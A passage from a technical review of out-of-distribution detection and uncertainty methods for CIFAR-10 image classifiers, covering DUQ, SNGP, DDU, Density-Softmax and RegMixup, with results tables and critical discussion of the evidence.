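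Yahiaoui and colleagues replace the Gaussian with boxes. They divide the CIFAR-10 training images of each class into clusters, about 70 per class if all 5,000 images in the class are kept. The lowest and highest values of every monitored quantity in a cluster define its box. These quantities include the final features and, for each channel in some earlier layers, its minimum, its maximum and the share of positions where it is active. The simplest score counts how many of a test image's values fall outside a box and takes the smallest count over the boxes of the predicted class. Another version adds up how far outside the values are.

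On OpenOOD's own CIFAR-10 networks, the different versions had AUROCs of 90.7% to 90.8% on near-OOD images and 94.5% to 95.2% on far-OOD images. They tied with nearest neighbours on near-OOD images and were about two points better on far-OOD images. In the paper's own breakdown, the far-OOD gain came from the early layers. With only the final features, the boxes reached 90.0% and 92.5%, slightly below nearest neighbours on both groups. Adding more early layers kept raising the far-OOD result, up to 95.5%, and left the near-OOD result almost unchanged.

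This fits the pattern in Lee and colleagues' work, since early layers help when the OOD images differ in low-level appearance. The experiment does not establish that boxes are a better summary than stored neighbours, because the nearest-neighbour baseline did not use those layers. In the method's favour, Yahiaoui and colleagues did not tune it on the validation outliers.

### Features from large-scale pretraining

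All the CIFAR-10 networks described so far learned their features from 50,000 small photographs. Ren and colleagues also computed distances with three networks that other researchers had pretrained on much larger collections: a vision transformer (ViT), BiT (a large ResNet) and CLIP, which learned to match pictures with their captions. They tested all three unchanged, and tested the ViT and BiT again after fine-tuning them (training them further) on CIFAR-10 with its labels. In both cases they computed the class averages and covariances from CIFAR-10. The table shows their 2021 AUROCs in percent, with CIFAR-100 as the OOD set.

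| Network | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, no pretraining | 88.49 | 89.71 | 89.27 |
| ViT, pretrained only | 84.88 | 89.73 | – |
| BiT, pretrained only | 86.70 | 89.87 | – |
| CLIP, pretrained only | 83.57 | 91.19 | – |
| ViT, fine-tuned | 99.87 | 98.82 | 99.50 |
| BiT, fine-tuned | 94.57 | 94.94 | 85.65 |

Without fine-tuning, the plain distance performs worse on pretrained features than on the small network's features. Pretrained features describe many properties unrelated to the ten classes, and these dominate the distance. The subtraction in the relative version removes much of this effect, and CLIP then scores 1.5 points higher than the WideResNet, even though it was never trained on CIFAR-10 labels.

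After fine-tuning, the ViT separates the two datasets almost perfectly, and the plain distance is now slightly better than the relative one. Ren and colleagues suspect that training with labels makes most of the features useful for telling the datasets apart, so there is little left to subtract. But MSP also reaches 99.5% on this network, so pretraining and architecture, rather than the choice of score, explain nearly all of the ViT's improvement over the WideResNet. For the fine-tuned BiT, the distance is far better than MSP, but that row may be unreliable because the BiT distance results for the reverse test, with CIFAR-100 as the ID set, are identical before and after fine-tuning, which looks like a copying error.

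*Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) also gives a human score for that reverse test. One of its authors tried to tell the two datasets apart by eye in three sessions of 940 to 1,700 images and had an AUROC of about 96%. Ren and colleagues' fine-tuned ViT reached 94.4% with the plain distance.

OpenOOD has no CIFAR-10 result for DINOv2, a network pretrained on unlabelled images. On ImageNet-1K, Zhang and colleagues added a linear classifier to DINOv2 and scored images by the classifier's outputs, not by distances in feature space. DINOv2 beat a vision transformer trained only on ImageNet-1K in every OOD test. CLIP was clearly better than that transformer on far-OOD images, but its results on near-OOD images were mixed.

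### Are the outliers still unseen?

CIFAR-100 contains apples, bottles and pickup trucks. The web photographs used to train CLIP almost certainly include them too, because the collection is so large. Under the label rule, these images are still OOD for a CIFAR-10 classifier, even if its network was pretrained on similar ones.

The ViT's result hints that this matters. Pickup trucks make up 1% of CIFAR-100, so an AUROC of 99.87% is possible only if their outlier scores are, on average, higher than those of at least 87% of the CIFAR-10 test images. A network that had learned only "automobile" and "truck" would be unlikely to give pickups such high scores, but one that had already learned what pickups look like could separate them easily.

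OpenOOD keeps the classes of its training outliers out of the test, but Zhang and colleagues exempt pretrained networks from the rule that training uses only ID images. The exemption is reasonable up to a point, since pretraining, unlike Outlier Exposure, never labels apples as outliers. But it can still teach the network the features that separate apples from frogs, which is much of what detection requires. *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* found that once a fine-tuned transformer's features form clean clusters, a few known outliers are enough to improve detection significantly.

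Whether this is a flaw depends on the claim. For a system that only has to reject apples, any pretrained network that does so is suitable, and its high AUROC is a reasonable estimate of performance on similar images. Testing whether a score measures epistemic uncertainty requires images missing from both the training and pretraining data, and only the developer can check this for a network trained on an undisclosed web collection. Pretrained networks therefore belong in a separate group when methods are compared, with MSP on the same network as the baseline.

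## Training networks so that feature distance is informative

Pretrained networks may already have features that separate apples from frogs. Training only on CIFAR-10 does little to encourage such features, because the loss depends only on telling the ten classes apart. The network can discard any information that doesn't help with this, so it may map an apple to the same features as a frog. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort et al., 2020) calls this failure feature collapse. A distance or density computed from the features cannot correct it, because images with the same feature vector always get the same score.

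Van Amersfoort and colleagues illustrate the cause with a problem that has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, both usually between −3 and 3. Apart from some noise, the label depends only on whether x₁ is positive, so the best classifier ignores x₂ and gives the same answer for (1, 1000) as for (1, 0). A model should flag a value of 1,000 if x₂ is a medical measurement, but it is right to ignore x₂ if it is the temperature on a distant planet. The designer can't tell from the training data which case applies, and so has to decide which changes in the input should change the features. DUQ, SNGP and DDU all assume that the features should change whenever the image does, by an amount related to the size of the change.

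### The two-sided Lipschitz condition

Write h(x) for the feature vector of image x. The assumption then becomes

L₁‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂‖x − x′‖

for every pair of images x and x′ and two positive constants L₁ and L₂. The lower bound (sensitivity) rules out feature collapse, because different images must have different features. The upper bound (smoothness) stops tiny changes in the pixels from causing large changes in the features. Smoothness alone is not enough, since a network that gives every image the same features satisfies any upper bound.

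Residual connections help with the lower bound. Most blocks of a ResNet compute x + f(x), which adds a learned change f(x) to the block's input x. If f stretches distances by at most a factor c, the triangle inequality gives

(1 − c)‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖(x + f(x)) − (x′ + f(x′))‖ ≤ (1 + c)‖x − x′‖

With c = 0.5, a block can shrink a distance by at most half and increase it by at most half.

Spectral normalisation limits c by rescaling each layer's weights during training to keep their spectral norm at or below a chosen limit. The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. Suppose a layer stretches one direction by 4 and multiplies another by 0.5. With a limit of 1, spectral normalisation divides all the layer's weights by 4, so the factors become 1 and 0.125, and the second direction moves closer to collapse. Spectral normalisation therefore supports the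 lower bound only when combined with residual connections, which pass the input on unchanged.

In practice the guarantee is weak. In one set of experiments with DDU, Mukhoti and colleagues chose the limit c = 3 by cross-validation, which makes the factor 1 − c negative, so the lower bound no longer rules anything out. A network that turns 3,072 pixel values into 640 features must also lose distance information along many input directions. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020), which introduced SNGP, requires the condition only on the much smaller set of realistic inputs, where a network can preserve distances while reducing dimensions.

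### DUQ: distance to a class centroid

DUQ, short for deterministic uncertainty quantification, replaces the softmax with a comparison between the image's features and one centroid per class:

K_k = exp(−‖W_k h − e_k‖² / (2nσ²))

Here h is the feature vector, W_k is a learned matrix for class k, e_k is the centroid, n is the number of entries in e_k, and the constant σ sets how fast K falls with distance. Van Amersfoort and colleagues used σ = 0.1 on CIFAR-10. With that setting, K is 0.88 when the average squared difference per entry is 0.0025, and 0.14 when it is 0.04. The classifier predicts the class with the largest K, and a low maximum means high uncertainty. Unlike softmax probabilities, the ten values don't have to sum to one, so an image of a house number can get a low value for every class.

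Training pushes K towards 1 for the correct class and towards 0 for the others, while each centroid follows a moving average of its class's features. This teaches the network nothing about images far from the training data, so DUQ adds a gradient penalty to the loss:

λ × (‖∇ₓ Σ K_k‖² − 1)²

The penalty is lowest when the gradient of the summed K values with respect to the pixels has length 1. A one-sided version, which penalised only gradients longer than 1, did not give good uncertainty estimates in a two-dimensional test. Van Amersfoort and colleagues say their explanation of the two-sided version is speculative. The gradient points in a single direction, so a network could satisfy the penalty and still ignore every change to the input at right angles to that direction.

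When a ResNet-18 was trained on CIFAR-10 and tested with SVHN as the OOD set, the penalty raised DUQ's AUROC from 86.1% to 92.7%. An ordinary softmax network, whose output layer DUQ replaces, reached 90.6%, so DUQ did better only with the penalty. The penalty also lowered accuracy from 94.2% to 93.2% and increased training time per epoch from 27 to 103 seconds. It helped much less when the network was trained on FashionMNIST clothing images and had to detect MNIST digits. The best setting raised AUROC from 94.8% to 95.5%, and the strongest penalty lowered it to 93.4%.

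### SNGP: a Gaussian process as the last layer

SNGP stands for spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Its predictions are certain near observed data and return to a fixed level of uncertainty far away. The logits of an ordinary final layer instead depend on which side of the decision boundaries a feature vector lies and how far it is from them. A network with such a layer can therefore become more confident that an image is a frog as the image moves away from all the training data.

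The Gaussian process measures similarity by exp(−‖h − h′‖²/2). Identical feature vectors have a similarity of 1, vectors one unit apart 0.61, and vectors three units apart 0.01. Computing this for every pair of CIFAR-10 training images would produce a matrix of 2.5 billion entries, so Liu and colleagues use an approximation:

1. Convert the feature vector h into D new features, φ(h) = √(2/D) cos(−Wh + b), where the random numbers in W and b stay fixed. The inner product of two converted vectors approximates the similarity above.
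2. Compute each logit as φ(h) · β_k, and learn the weights β_k together with the rest of the network.
3. After training, estimate how uncertain the weights are from the matrix Σ_k = (I + Σ_i p_ik(1 − p_ik) φ_i φ_iᵀ)⁻¹, where p_ik is the probability of class k for training image i.
4. For a test image, compute the variance of each logit, φᵀΣ_kφ, and shrink the logits when the variance is large.

Training images reduce the variance only in the directions that their converted features occupy. If an unfamiliar image's converted features point in another direction, it keeps nearly all of the initial variance, which makes its predicted probabilities more even. The cosine also limits the length of φ(h) to at most √2, so a very long feature vector can't produce arbitrarily large logits.

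Liu and colleagues justify this behaviour by asking which prediction has the lowest Brier score in the worst case. Their answer is a weighted average:

p(class) = P(ID) × p(class given ID) + P(OOD) × 1/10

If an image has a 30% chance of being ID, and the classifier would give "frog" 98% if it were, the best probability for "frog" is 0.3 × 0.98 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 36%. The 0.1 comes from splitting the probability evenly across CIFAR-10's ten classes. A house number belongs to none of those classes, so for that image an even split is only a sign that it may be OOD.

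*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, still counts SNGP among the strongest single-network methods, but notes that it captures the uncertainty around one trained network and misses the disagreement among networks trained from different starting points. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), the longer account of SNGP, recommends combining it with deep ensembles and data augmentation.

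### DDU: a Gaussian for each class

Mukhoti and colleagues asked whether a network with well-behaved features needs the special output layers of DUQ and SNGP at all. DDU keeps the ordinary softmax and adds a density estimate after training:

1. Train a residual network on CIFAR-10 with spectral normalisation and the ordinary loss.
2. Run the training images through the finished network and collect their feature vectors.
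3. For each class k, compute the average feature vector μ_k and the covariance matrix C_k.
4. For a test image with features h, compute the density q(h) = (1/10) Σ N(h; μ_k, C_k), where N is the Gaussian density, and use −ln q(h) as the score for epistemic uncertainty. If the classes differ in size, weight each one by its share of the training images instead of 1/10.
5. If the density is high, use the softmax entropy to measure aleatoric uncertainty. If it is low, don't rely on the softmax output.

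With d features, the log density of one class is

ln N(h; μ_k, C_k) = −½ [(h − μ_k)ᵀ C_k⁻¹ (h − μ_k) + ln det C_k + d ln 2π]

The first term is the squared Mahalanobis distance, computed with the class's own covariance matrix instead of a shared one. The second depends on how widely the class is spread. Suppose there is only one feature, with a variance of 1 for frogs and 25 for trucks. An image two standard deviations from either class's average has a squared distance of 4 from that class, but the log density is −2.9 for frogs and −4.5 for trucks, because truck images are spread over a wider range.

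The software should work with log densities throughout. With a ResNet-18, the average log density of the CIFAR-10 test images was −325, or a density of about 10⁻¹⁴¹, which rounds to zero in standard 32-bit floating point.

The Gaussians could also replace the softmax as the classifier, but their probabilities are less well calibrated. On a WideResNet-28-10, their accuracy was 95.9%, compared with 96.0% for the softmax, but their ECE was 4.1%, compared with 2.2% for the softmax before temperature scaling. Mukhoti and colleagues explain that one mixture of Gaussians generally can't be the best model of both the features and the labels. DDU therefore models them separately, so temperature scaling can improve the softmax's calibration without changing the feature density.

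### How many images a covariance matrix needs

The feature vector of a WideResNet-28-10 has 640 entries, so each class's covariance matrix has 205,120 distinct numbers to estimate. The features of N images vary in at most N − 1 directions. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, which is enough to cover all 640 directions. CIFAR-100 has only 500, so each class's training features have no variation in at least 141 directions. The estimated covariance matrix is then singular, so it has no inverse and the log of its determinant is minus infinity.

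The usual fix is to add a small constant ε to each variance on the diagonal, but the result can depend heavily on ε. If a test image lies 0.1 units from its class average in one of the empty directions, that direction adds 0.01/ε to its squared distance, which is 10,000 for ε = 10⁻⁶ and 1 for ε = 0.01. The DDU paper reports results for CIFAR-100, but its algorithm has no such constant, so anyone who reproduces those results has to add some form of regularisation and should report the value used. ImageNet has the same problem, because it has about 1,300 images per class, fewer than the 2,048 features in a ResNet-50.

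The effect may be severe when the training set is small. Mukhoti and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, which has 512 features, on subsets of Dirty-MNIST, a digit dataset. The average log density of the test images was −1,279 with about 1,200 training images per class and around −8 × 10¹³ with about 240. They interpret the rise in density with more data as a fall in epistemic uncertainty, but a jump of that size more likely comes from the singular covariance matrices. On CIFAR-10, where the smallest subset had 500 images per class, the average rose from −1,715 to −325 as the training set grew, while the softmax entropy changed little. This result supports their interpretation better.

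Even with 5,000 images per class, the covariance matrix fits the training images too closely. If the 640 features were exactly Gaussian, the training images would have an average squared distance of 640 from their class average, while new images from the same class would average 734. Mukhoti and colleagues suggest taking the detection threshold from the training images, but in this Gaussian case a threshold that flags 1% of them would be about 718 and would flag nearly two thirds of new ID images. Real features aren't Gaussian, so the actual error will differ, but setting the threshold on held-out images avoids the problem.

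### DDU's results on CIFAR-10

The table shows the percentages Mukhoti and colleagues report in the preprint for a WideResNet-28-10, averaged over 25 runs. The last three columns are AUROCs.

| Method | Accuracy | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 95.98 | 94.44 | 89.39 | 88.42 |
| Energy | 95.98 | 94.56 | 88.89 | 88.11 |
| DUQ | 94.6 | 93.71 | 85.92 | 86.83 |
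| SNGP | 96.04 | 94.0 | 91.13 | 89.97 |
| DDU | 95.97 | 97.86 | 91.34 | 91.07 |

DDU had the best AUROC on every OOD set without losing accuracy, and its performance was close to that of an ensemble of five networks. It beat SNGP by nearly four points on SVHN but by only 0.2 points on CIFAR-100. SNGP outperformed softmax entropy on the two near-OOD sets but not on SVHN.

DUQ was worse than softmax entropy on all three sets, although it had beaten an ordinary softmax network on SVHN in its own paper. DUQ's AUROC on SVHN was only a point higher in this comparison than in that paper, while the softmax baseline's was almost four points higher. The two papers used different networks and training recipes, and the stronger baseline reversed the ranking. DDU's advantage also depends on the network. With a ResNet-50, DDU was only about one point better than softmax entropy on each set.

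Mukhoti and colleagues built Dirty-MNIST to test whether DDU separates the two kinds of uncertainty. Half of the dataset is ordinary handwritten digits, and the other half is artificial blends of two digits, each blend having several plausible labels. They used pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST as the OOD set. A good epistemic score should be low for the blends and high for the clothing.

| Network | AUROC, softmax entropy | AUROC, feature density |
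|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 84.2 | 71.4 |
| VGG-16 | 84.0 | 89.0 |
| ResNet-18 with spectral normalisation | 83.0 | 99.9 |

Softmax entropy did about equally well on all three networks. Density worked almost perfectly on the ResNet-18 but did worse than entropy on LeNet, a small early network.

The distinction also helped in active learning, where the classifier chooses which images to have labelled. With a pool of 60 ambiguous digits for every clear one, DDU reached 70% accuracy after 240 labels. Choosing images by softmax entropy never raised accuracy much above 50%, because entropy is also high for ambiguous digits, which are of little use for training.

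### Does the smoothness constraint cause the gain?

The Dirty-MNIST comparison can't show why DDU works. The ResNet-18 differs from LeNet and VGG-16 in its architecture, including its residual connections, and in its use of spectral normalisation. Mukhoti and colleagues did not include a ResNet-18 without spectral normalisation. Their CIFAR-10 experiments provide better evidence because they tested both scores with and without spectral normalisation. The table shows AUROCs in percent.

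| Network and score | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, entropy | 94.44 | 89.39 | 88.42 |
| WideResNet, density | 96.08 | 90.94 | 90.62 |
| WideResNet with spectral normalisation, entropy | 94.05 | 90.02 | 89.07 |
| WideResNet with spectral normalisation, density | 97.86 | 91.34 | 91.07 |
| VGG-16, entropy | 85.76 | 82.48 | 83.07 |
| VGG-16, density | 89.25 | 86.55 | 86.78 |
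| VGG-16 with spectral normalisation, density | 89.62 | 86.37 | 86.63 |

On the WideResNet without spectral normalisation, scoring by density instead of entropy raised the AUROC by 1.6 points on SVHN, 1.6 on CIFAR-100 and 2.2 on Tiny ImageNet. Adding spectral normalisation raised it by a further 1.8, 0.4 and 0.5 points, respectively. Spectral normalisation therefore accounted for about half of DDU's gain on SVHN, but only about a fifth of its gain on the two near-OOD sets, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet.

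Mukhoti and colleagues acknowledge that spectral normalisation has a small effect and suggest that sensitivity, which residual connections provide, matters more than smoothness. Their evidence is that VGG-16, which has no residual connections, has much lower AUROCs than the WideResNet. But VGG-16 is also a weaker classifier, with an accuracy of 93.6% compared with the WideResNet's 96.0%. Density improved on entropy by 3.5 to 4.1 points on VGG-16, more than on the WideResNet. If the missing residual connections had made VGG-16's features collapse badly, this gain should have been smaller. Some collapse may still have occurred, but the experiment doesn't isolate its effect.

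The paper also attributes an earlier density method's low AUROC, 74% for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, to the lack of any constraint. But that method used a ResNet too, and density on the unconstrained WideResNet reached 96%, so something else must explain most of the difference.

With CIFAR-100 as the training set, spectral normalisation left the density score's AUROC on SVHN at 87.5% and raised it on Tiny ImageNet from 78.1% to 83.1%. This is the reverse of the pattern for CIFAR-10. The singular covariance matrices make these results harder to interpret.

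In *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021) varied the strength of the constraint to test whether a stronger one gives better uncertainty estimates, as it should if it works as intended. They trained networks on MNIST, rotated the test digits by up to 180 degrees, and measured how well each score separated correct predictions from wrong ones. For DUQ, the correlation between penalty strength and score quality was −0.83, so the score generally got worse as the penalty grew stronger. The correlation was −0.30 for DDU and 0.58 for SNGP. Their OOD tests showed no strong relationship between strength and quality.

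They suspect that the problem is the distance used in the Lipschitz condition, which compares images pixel by pixel and often disagrees with how similar they look. If we shift a fine black-and-white chequerboard sideways by one square, every pixel changes, although the pattern looks the same. A network that preserved this distance would have to give the two images very different features. Liu and colleagues had argued that the two bounds together lead the network to preserve a more meaningful distance, but the weak correlations are evidence against this.

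Postels and colleagues also tested the methods on CIFAR-10-C with a ResNet-50. The table shows the AUROC for separating correct predictions from wrong ones.

| Score | AUROC on CIFAR-10-C, % |
|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 78.2 |
| DUQ | 77.3 |
| SNGP | 83.3 |
| DDU density | 67.3 |

SNGP was the only distance-aware method to beat softmax entropy. In a similar test on simulated driving scenes, where models labeled every pixel, DDU had an AUROC of 47%, slightly worse than chance, compared with 85% for the softmax.

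These results don't contradict DDU's success at OOD detection, because the two papers evaluate corrupted images differently. Mukhoti and colleagues count every corrupted photograph as OOD, while Postels and colleagues penalise a high uncertainty score if the classifier still recognises the object. DDU also uses softmax entropy to identify ambiguous images, so judging it by density alone omits half of the method. But it uses the entropy only when the density is high, so it can't accept an unusual-looking image that the network classifies correctly. The networks that Postels and colleagues tested were also rather weak, with an accuracy of about 88% on clean CIFAR-10 images. SNGP's advantage is still plausible, because its score depends on the predicted probabilities as well as on distance.

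Anyone who uses DDU as a baseline should therefore also report its density score on an ordinary network. This takes only one pass through the training images and shows whether an improvement comes from the features or from the Gaussians.

### Density-Softmax: density as a temperature for each image

DDU leaves the user with two numbers to combine. Bui and Liu (2024), in *Density-Softmax*, build the density into the probabilities by multiplying all ten logits by it:

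p_k = exp(q z_k) / Σ_j exp(q z_j)

Here q is the feature density, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Multiplying the logits by q is temperature scaling with a separate temperature, 1/q, for each image. If the frog logit is 6 and the other nine logits are 0, the frog probability is 98% for q = 1, 69% for q = 0.5 and 17% for q = 0.1, and it approaches 10% as q approaches 0.

Training has three stages. The first trains the network with the ordinary loss and a gradient penalty, which pushes the largest ratio of feature change to pixel change towards 1. The second freezes the features and fits a normalising flow to them, which is a density model that uses reversible transformations and can fit shapes that a Gaussian can't. The third retrains the final layer with the scaled densities in place, so that it adapts to them.

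Bui and Liu compared the methods on a WideResNet-28-10, averaged over ten runs. The table shows percentages for CIFAR-10 and its corrupted version.

| Method | ECE, clean | ECE, CIFAR-10-C | Accuracy, CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 2.3 | 15.3 | 76.1 |
| DDU without temperature scaling | 2.4 | 15.3 | 76.0 |
| SNGP | 0.7 | 7.8 | 78.5 |
| Density-Softmax | 1.0 | 6.0 | 79.2 |

Density-Softmax had the lowest calibration error on corrupted images and made predictions almost as fast as an ordinary network. The comparison puts DDU at a disadvantage, since DDU relies on temperature scaling to calibrate its ordinary softmax. Even with scaling, a single temperature chosen on clean images might not be enough for corrupted ones.

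Removing the gradient penalty reduced accuracy on the most severe defocus blur from 91.2% to 78.6%. Removing the density instead raised the ECE on clean CIFAR-10 from 1% to 3%. The blur result supports the claim that smoothness protects against corruption, but it doesn't show that the penalty prevents feature collapse. The penalty controls only the largest response of the features, so they could still ignore other changes in the image.

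The evidence on OOD detection is more limited. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, Bui and Liu plot the entropy on CIFAR-100 images, which was higher for Density-Softmax than for the other methods, but their numerical results are for networks trained on CIFAR-100. With CIFAR-10 as the OOD set, Density-Softmax had an AUPR of 80.4%, SNGP 80.1% and DDU 79.7%. With SVHN as the OOD set, SNGP had 92.3%, Density-Softmax 91.0% and DDU 89.0%. Mukhoti and colleagues had found that DDU had a higher AUROC than SNGP on the same pair of datasets, so the ranking of these methods has differed between groups' experiments.

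## Training on mixed images: mixup and RegMixup

DUQ, SNGP and DDU constrain the network and leave the training images as they are. Mixup does the reverse. It trains an ordinary network on weighted averages of two photographs and averages their labels with the same weights:

x̄ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ

ȳ = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ

Here y is a label written as ten numbers, 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and λ is a random weight between 0 and 1. Suppose xᵢ is a cat, xⱼ is a dog and λ = 0.7. If a pixel has a red value of 200 in the cat photograph and 100 in the dog photograph, it gets 0.7 × 200 + 0.3 × 100 = 170 in the blend. The result looks like a cat with a faint dog laid over it, and its label is 70% cat and 30% dog. The loss for this image is

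−0.7 ln p_cat − 0.3 ln p_dog

The loss is lowest, at 0.61, when the network predicts 70% cat and 30% dog. A prediction of 98% cat and 1% dog gives a loss of 1.40, so training pushes the network to make less confident predictions on the blend.

Ordinary training fits the network to 50,000 separate points and does not constrain its behaviour between them. Mixup adds training examples along the lines that connect those points. Statisticians call this vicinal risk minimisation, because it trains on the vicinity of each example as well as, or instead of, the example.

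### Weak and strong mixing

The weight λ comes from a Beta(α, α) distribution, which is symmetric around 0.5 and has a standard deviation of 1 / (2√(2α + 1)). A larger α therefore tends to blend the two images more evenly.

| | Beta(0.2, 0.2) | Beta(20, 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of λ | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| Blends in which one image has over 90% of the weight | about two thirds | almost none |
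| Average entropy of the label, for two different classes | 0.23 nats | 0.68 nats |

With α = 0.2, one image usually dominates the blend. Raising α to 20 makes nearly every blend close to half and half, with about 95% of the weights between 0.35 and 0.65.

Mixup on its own works best with weak mixing. When Pinto and colleagues tried nine values of α on CIFAR-10, their WideResNet-28-10 had its highest validation accuracy, 96.8%, at α = 0.3, and fell to 96.3% at α = 20. Strong mixing reduced accuracy more on ImageNet, from 77.1% at α = 0.1 to 71.5% at α = 20. They attribute this to half-and-half blends looking too different from the clean photographs the network classifies at test time.

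### Why mixup alone can weaken detection

The weight λ is almost never exactly 0 or 1, so a mixup network isn't trained on clean images with hard labels (labels that give one class 100%). About one pair in ten combines two images of the same class, which produces a hard label but still a blended image. With α = 0.3, labels for pairs from different classes have an average entropy of 0.30 nats. The network learns to make less confident predictions, and it continues to do so on clean images.

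Pinto and colleagues' WideResNet was overconfident on clean CIFAR-10 images after ordinary training and underconfident after mixup. To calibrate it, they chose a temperature of T = 1.32 after ordinary training, which makes its probabilities more even, and T = 0.73 after mixup, which makes them sharper.

Mixup harms OOD detection when it raises the entropy of ID images enough to overlap with that of OOD images. Underconfidence alone would not have this effect. If mixup added 0.3 nats to the entropy of every image, the ranking and the AUROC would stay the same. The overlap seems to have increased for the WideResNet, since mixup lowered its AUROC on all three OOD sets while raising its accuracy. Temperature scaling can correct the underconfidence, but it can't restore the lost detection performance.

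Pinto and colleagues point out that their result contradicts Thulasidasan and colleagues (2019), who suggested that mixup also gives reliable uncertainty estimates for OOD data. The two positions are easier to reconcile if "reliable" means less overconfident. Suppose an ordinary network gives frogs a top probability of 99% and house numbers 90%, while a mixup network gives both about 80%. The mixup network is less overconfident about the house numbers, but its confidence no longer separates them from frogs. Anyone citing mixup for OOD uncertainty should therefore check whether the evidence is lower confidence on OOD images or a higher AUROC.

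### RegMixup: keeping the clean images

RegMixup adds the mixup loss to the ordinary loss instead of replacing it:

loss = CE(p(x), y) + η × CE(p(x̄), ȳ)

CE is the cross-entropy, −Σ y_k ln p_k, and η sets the weight of the blended images. Each training step works as follows:

1. Take a batch of 128 clean images and draw one λ from Beta(α, α) for the whole batch.
2. Pair each image with another image chosen at random from the same batch, and blend the two images and their labels.
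3. Compute the ordinary loss on the clean batch and the mixup loss on the blended batch.
4. Add the two losses, with the second multiplied by η, and update the network.

Dividing the total by 1 + η gives a weighted average of the two losses, in which the clean images have weight 1 / (1 + η). With η = 1, clean and blended images count equally. Pinto and colleagues tried η = 0.1, 1 and 2 and found the choice made little difference. At α = 20, for example, validation accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 96.7%, 97.3% and 97.2%, respectively. They used η = 1 in all their main experiments.

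Mixup alone works better with weak mixing, but adding clean images to the training loss makes strong mixing work better. With η = 1, the WideResNet's validation accuracy rose from 96.0% at α = 0.1 to 97.3% at α = 20, and Pinto and colleagues chose α = 20 for CIFAR-10 and α = 10 for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The network learns about clean images directly, so the blends can differ from them much more. Weak mixing might even work against the clean loss, because it trains the network to give different predictions for two images that look almost the same.

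Pinto and colleagues chose α by accuracy, without using any OOD images. According to the paper's appendix, they held out 10% of the training images to make this choice for the CIFAR datasets. The main text instead mentions 10% of the test set, a split the appendix describes only for ImageNet.

Training with RegMixup takes about 1.5 times as long as ordinary training, compared with 1.2 times for mixup and nearly four times for AugMix. Prediction requires no extra computation, because the trained network has the usual architecture and needs only one pass per image.

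### The entropy barrier

An even blend of a cat and a dog has a target of roughly 50% for each class, with an entropy close to 0.69 nats, while the clean cat image has a target of 100% for cat, with an entropy of 0. To minimise both losses, a network has to be confident on clean photographs and uncertain on strong blends. Pinto and colleagues argue that the blends act as substitutes for OOD images, so that the network learns to be uncertain about unfamiliar inputs in general.

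The RegMixup paper blended 1,000 pairs of CIFAR-10 images from different classes, making 20 blends of each pair in equal steps from one image to the other. The ordinary WideResNet had low entropy along the whole path, even where the picture was half one class and half another. The mixup network had raised entropy nearly everywhere, including close to the clean images. The RegMixup network had low entropy at both ends and high entropy in between, which the paper calls an "entropy barrier" between in-distribution and out-of-distribution images.

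The test blends are of the same kind as the training blends, so the barrier shows that the network has learned its training task. It is weaker evidence of how the network handles images of house numbers, which are not averages of two CIFAR-10 photographs and may not produce similar features. The AUROCs on real OOD images are a better test of the claim.

A related experiment suggests that RegMixup also changes the features. Pinto and colleagues measured the ratio of the spread between class averages to the spread within classes (the Fisher criterion) on CIFAR-10-C. The ratio fell for every network as the corruption became more severe, but it was usually highest for RegMixup. Tighter, better-separated classes could explain both RegMixup's accuracy and its detection results without any barrier.

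### Results on CIFAR-10

The table gives the 2022 results of Pinto and colleagues for a WideResNet-28-10, in percent. The last three columns are AUROCs.

| Training | Accuracy | Accuracy, CIFAR-10-C | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.14 | 76.60 | 96.00 | 88.61 | 86.44 |
| Mixup | 97.01 | 81.68 | 87.53 | 83.17 | 84.02 |
| RegMixup | 97.46 | 83.13 | 96.72 | 89.63 | 90.19 |
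| AugMix | 96.40 | 90.02 | 91.30 | 89.78 | 88.99 |
| SNGP | 95.98 | 78.37 | 95.25 | 90.61 | 90.01 |
| Ensemble of five | 96.75 | 78.32 | 97.53 | 91.25 | 89.52 |

RegMixup recovers everything that mixup lost and also improves on ordinary training, raising AUROC by 3.8 points on Tiny ImageNet but only 1.0 on CIFAR-100 and 0.7 on SVHN. The paper averages five runs but gives no standard deviations, so the two smaller gains are hard to judge. The gain on SVHN was much larger for a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-100, whose AUROC rose from 79.7% to 89.3%. With CIFAR-10 as the OOD set, RegMixup added only 0.2 points for this model.

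The accuracy results are stronger, with RegMixup beating ordinary training by 6.5 points on CIFAR-10-C and, under natural shifts, by 2.1 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.3 on CIFAR-10.2. RegMixup's robustness therefore doesn't seem to depend on its training images resembling the test corruptions, whereas AugMix's may.

Calibration also improved on clean images. After temperature scaling, ECE was 1.3% for ordinary training, 0.9% for mixup and 0.6% for RegMixup. On CIFAR-10-C, mixup had a lower ECE than RegMixup (7.5% against 9.6%), while ordinary training had 12.6% and AugMix had 4.8%. Mixup's lower confidence may help here, because it leaves the network less overconfident when its accuracy falls.

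### What the published table can support

Pinto and colleagues write that SNGP on CIFAR-100 was the only case in which a single-network method beat RegMixup at OOD detection. In their results, however, AugMix also scored higher on CIFAR-100, by 0.15 points, which puts RegMixup third among the single networks on that set. A margin that small could easily be chance.

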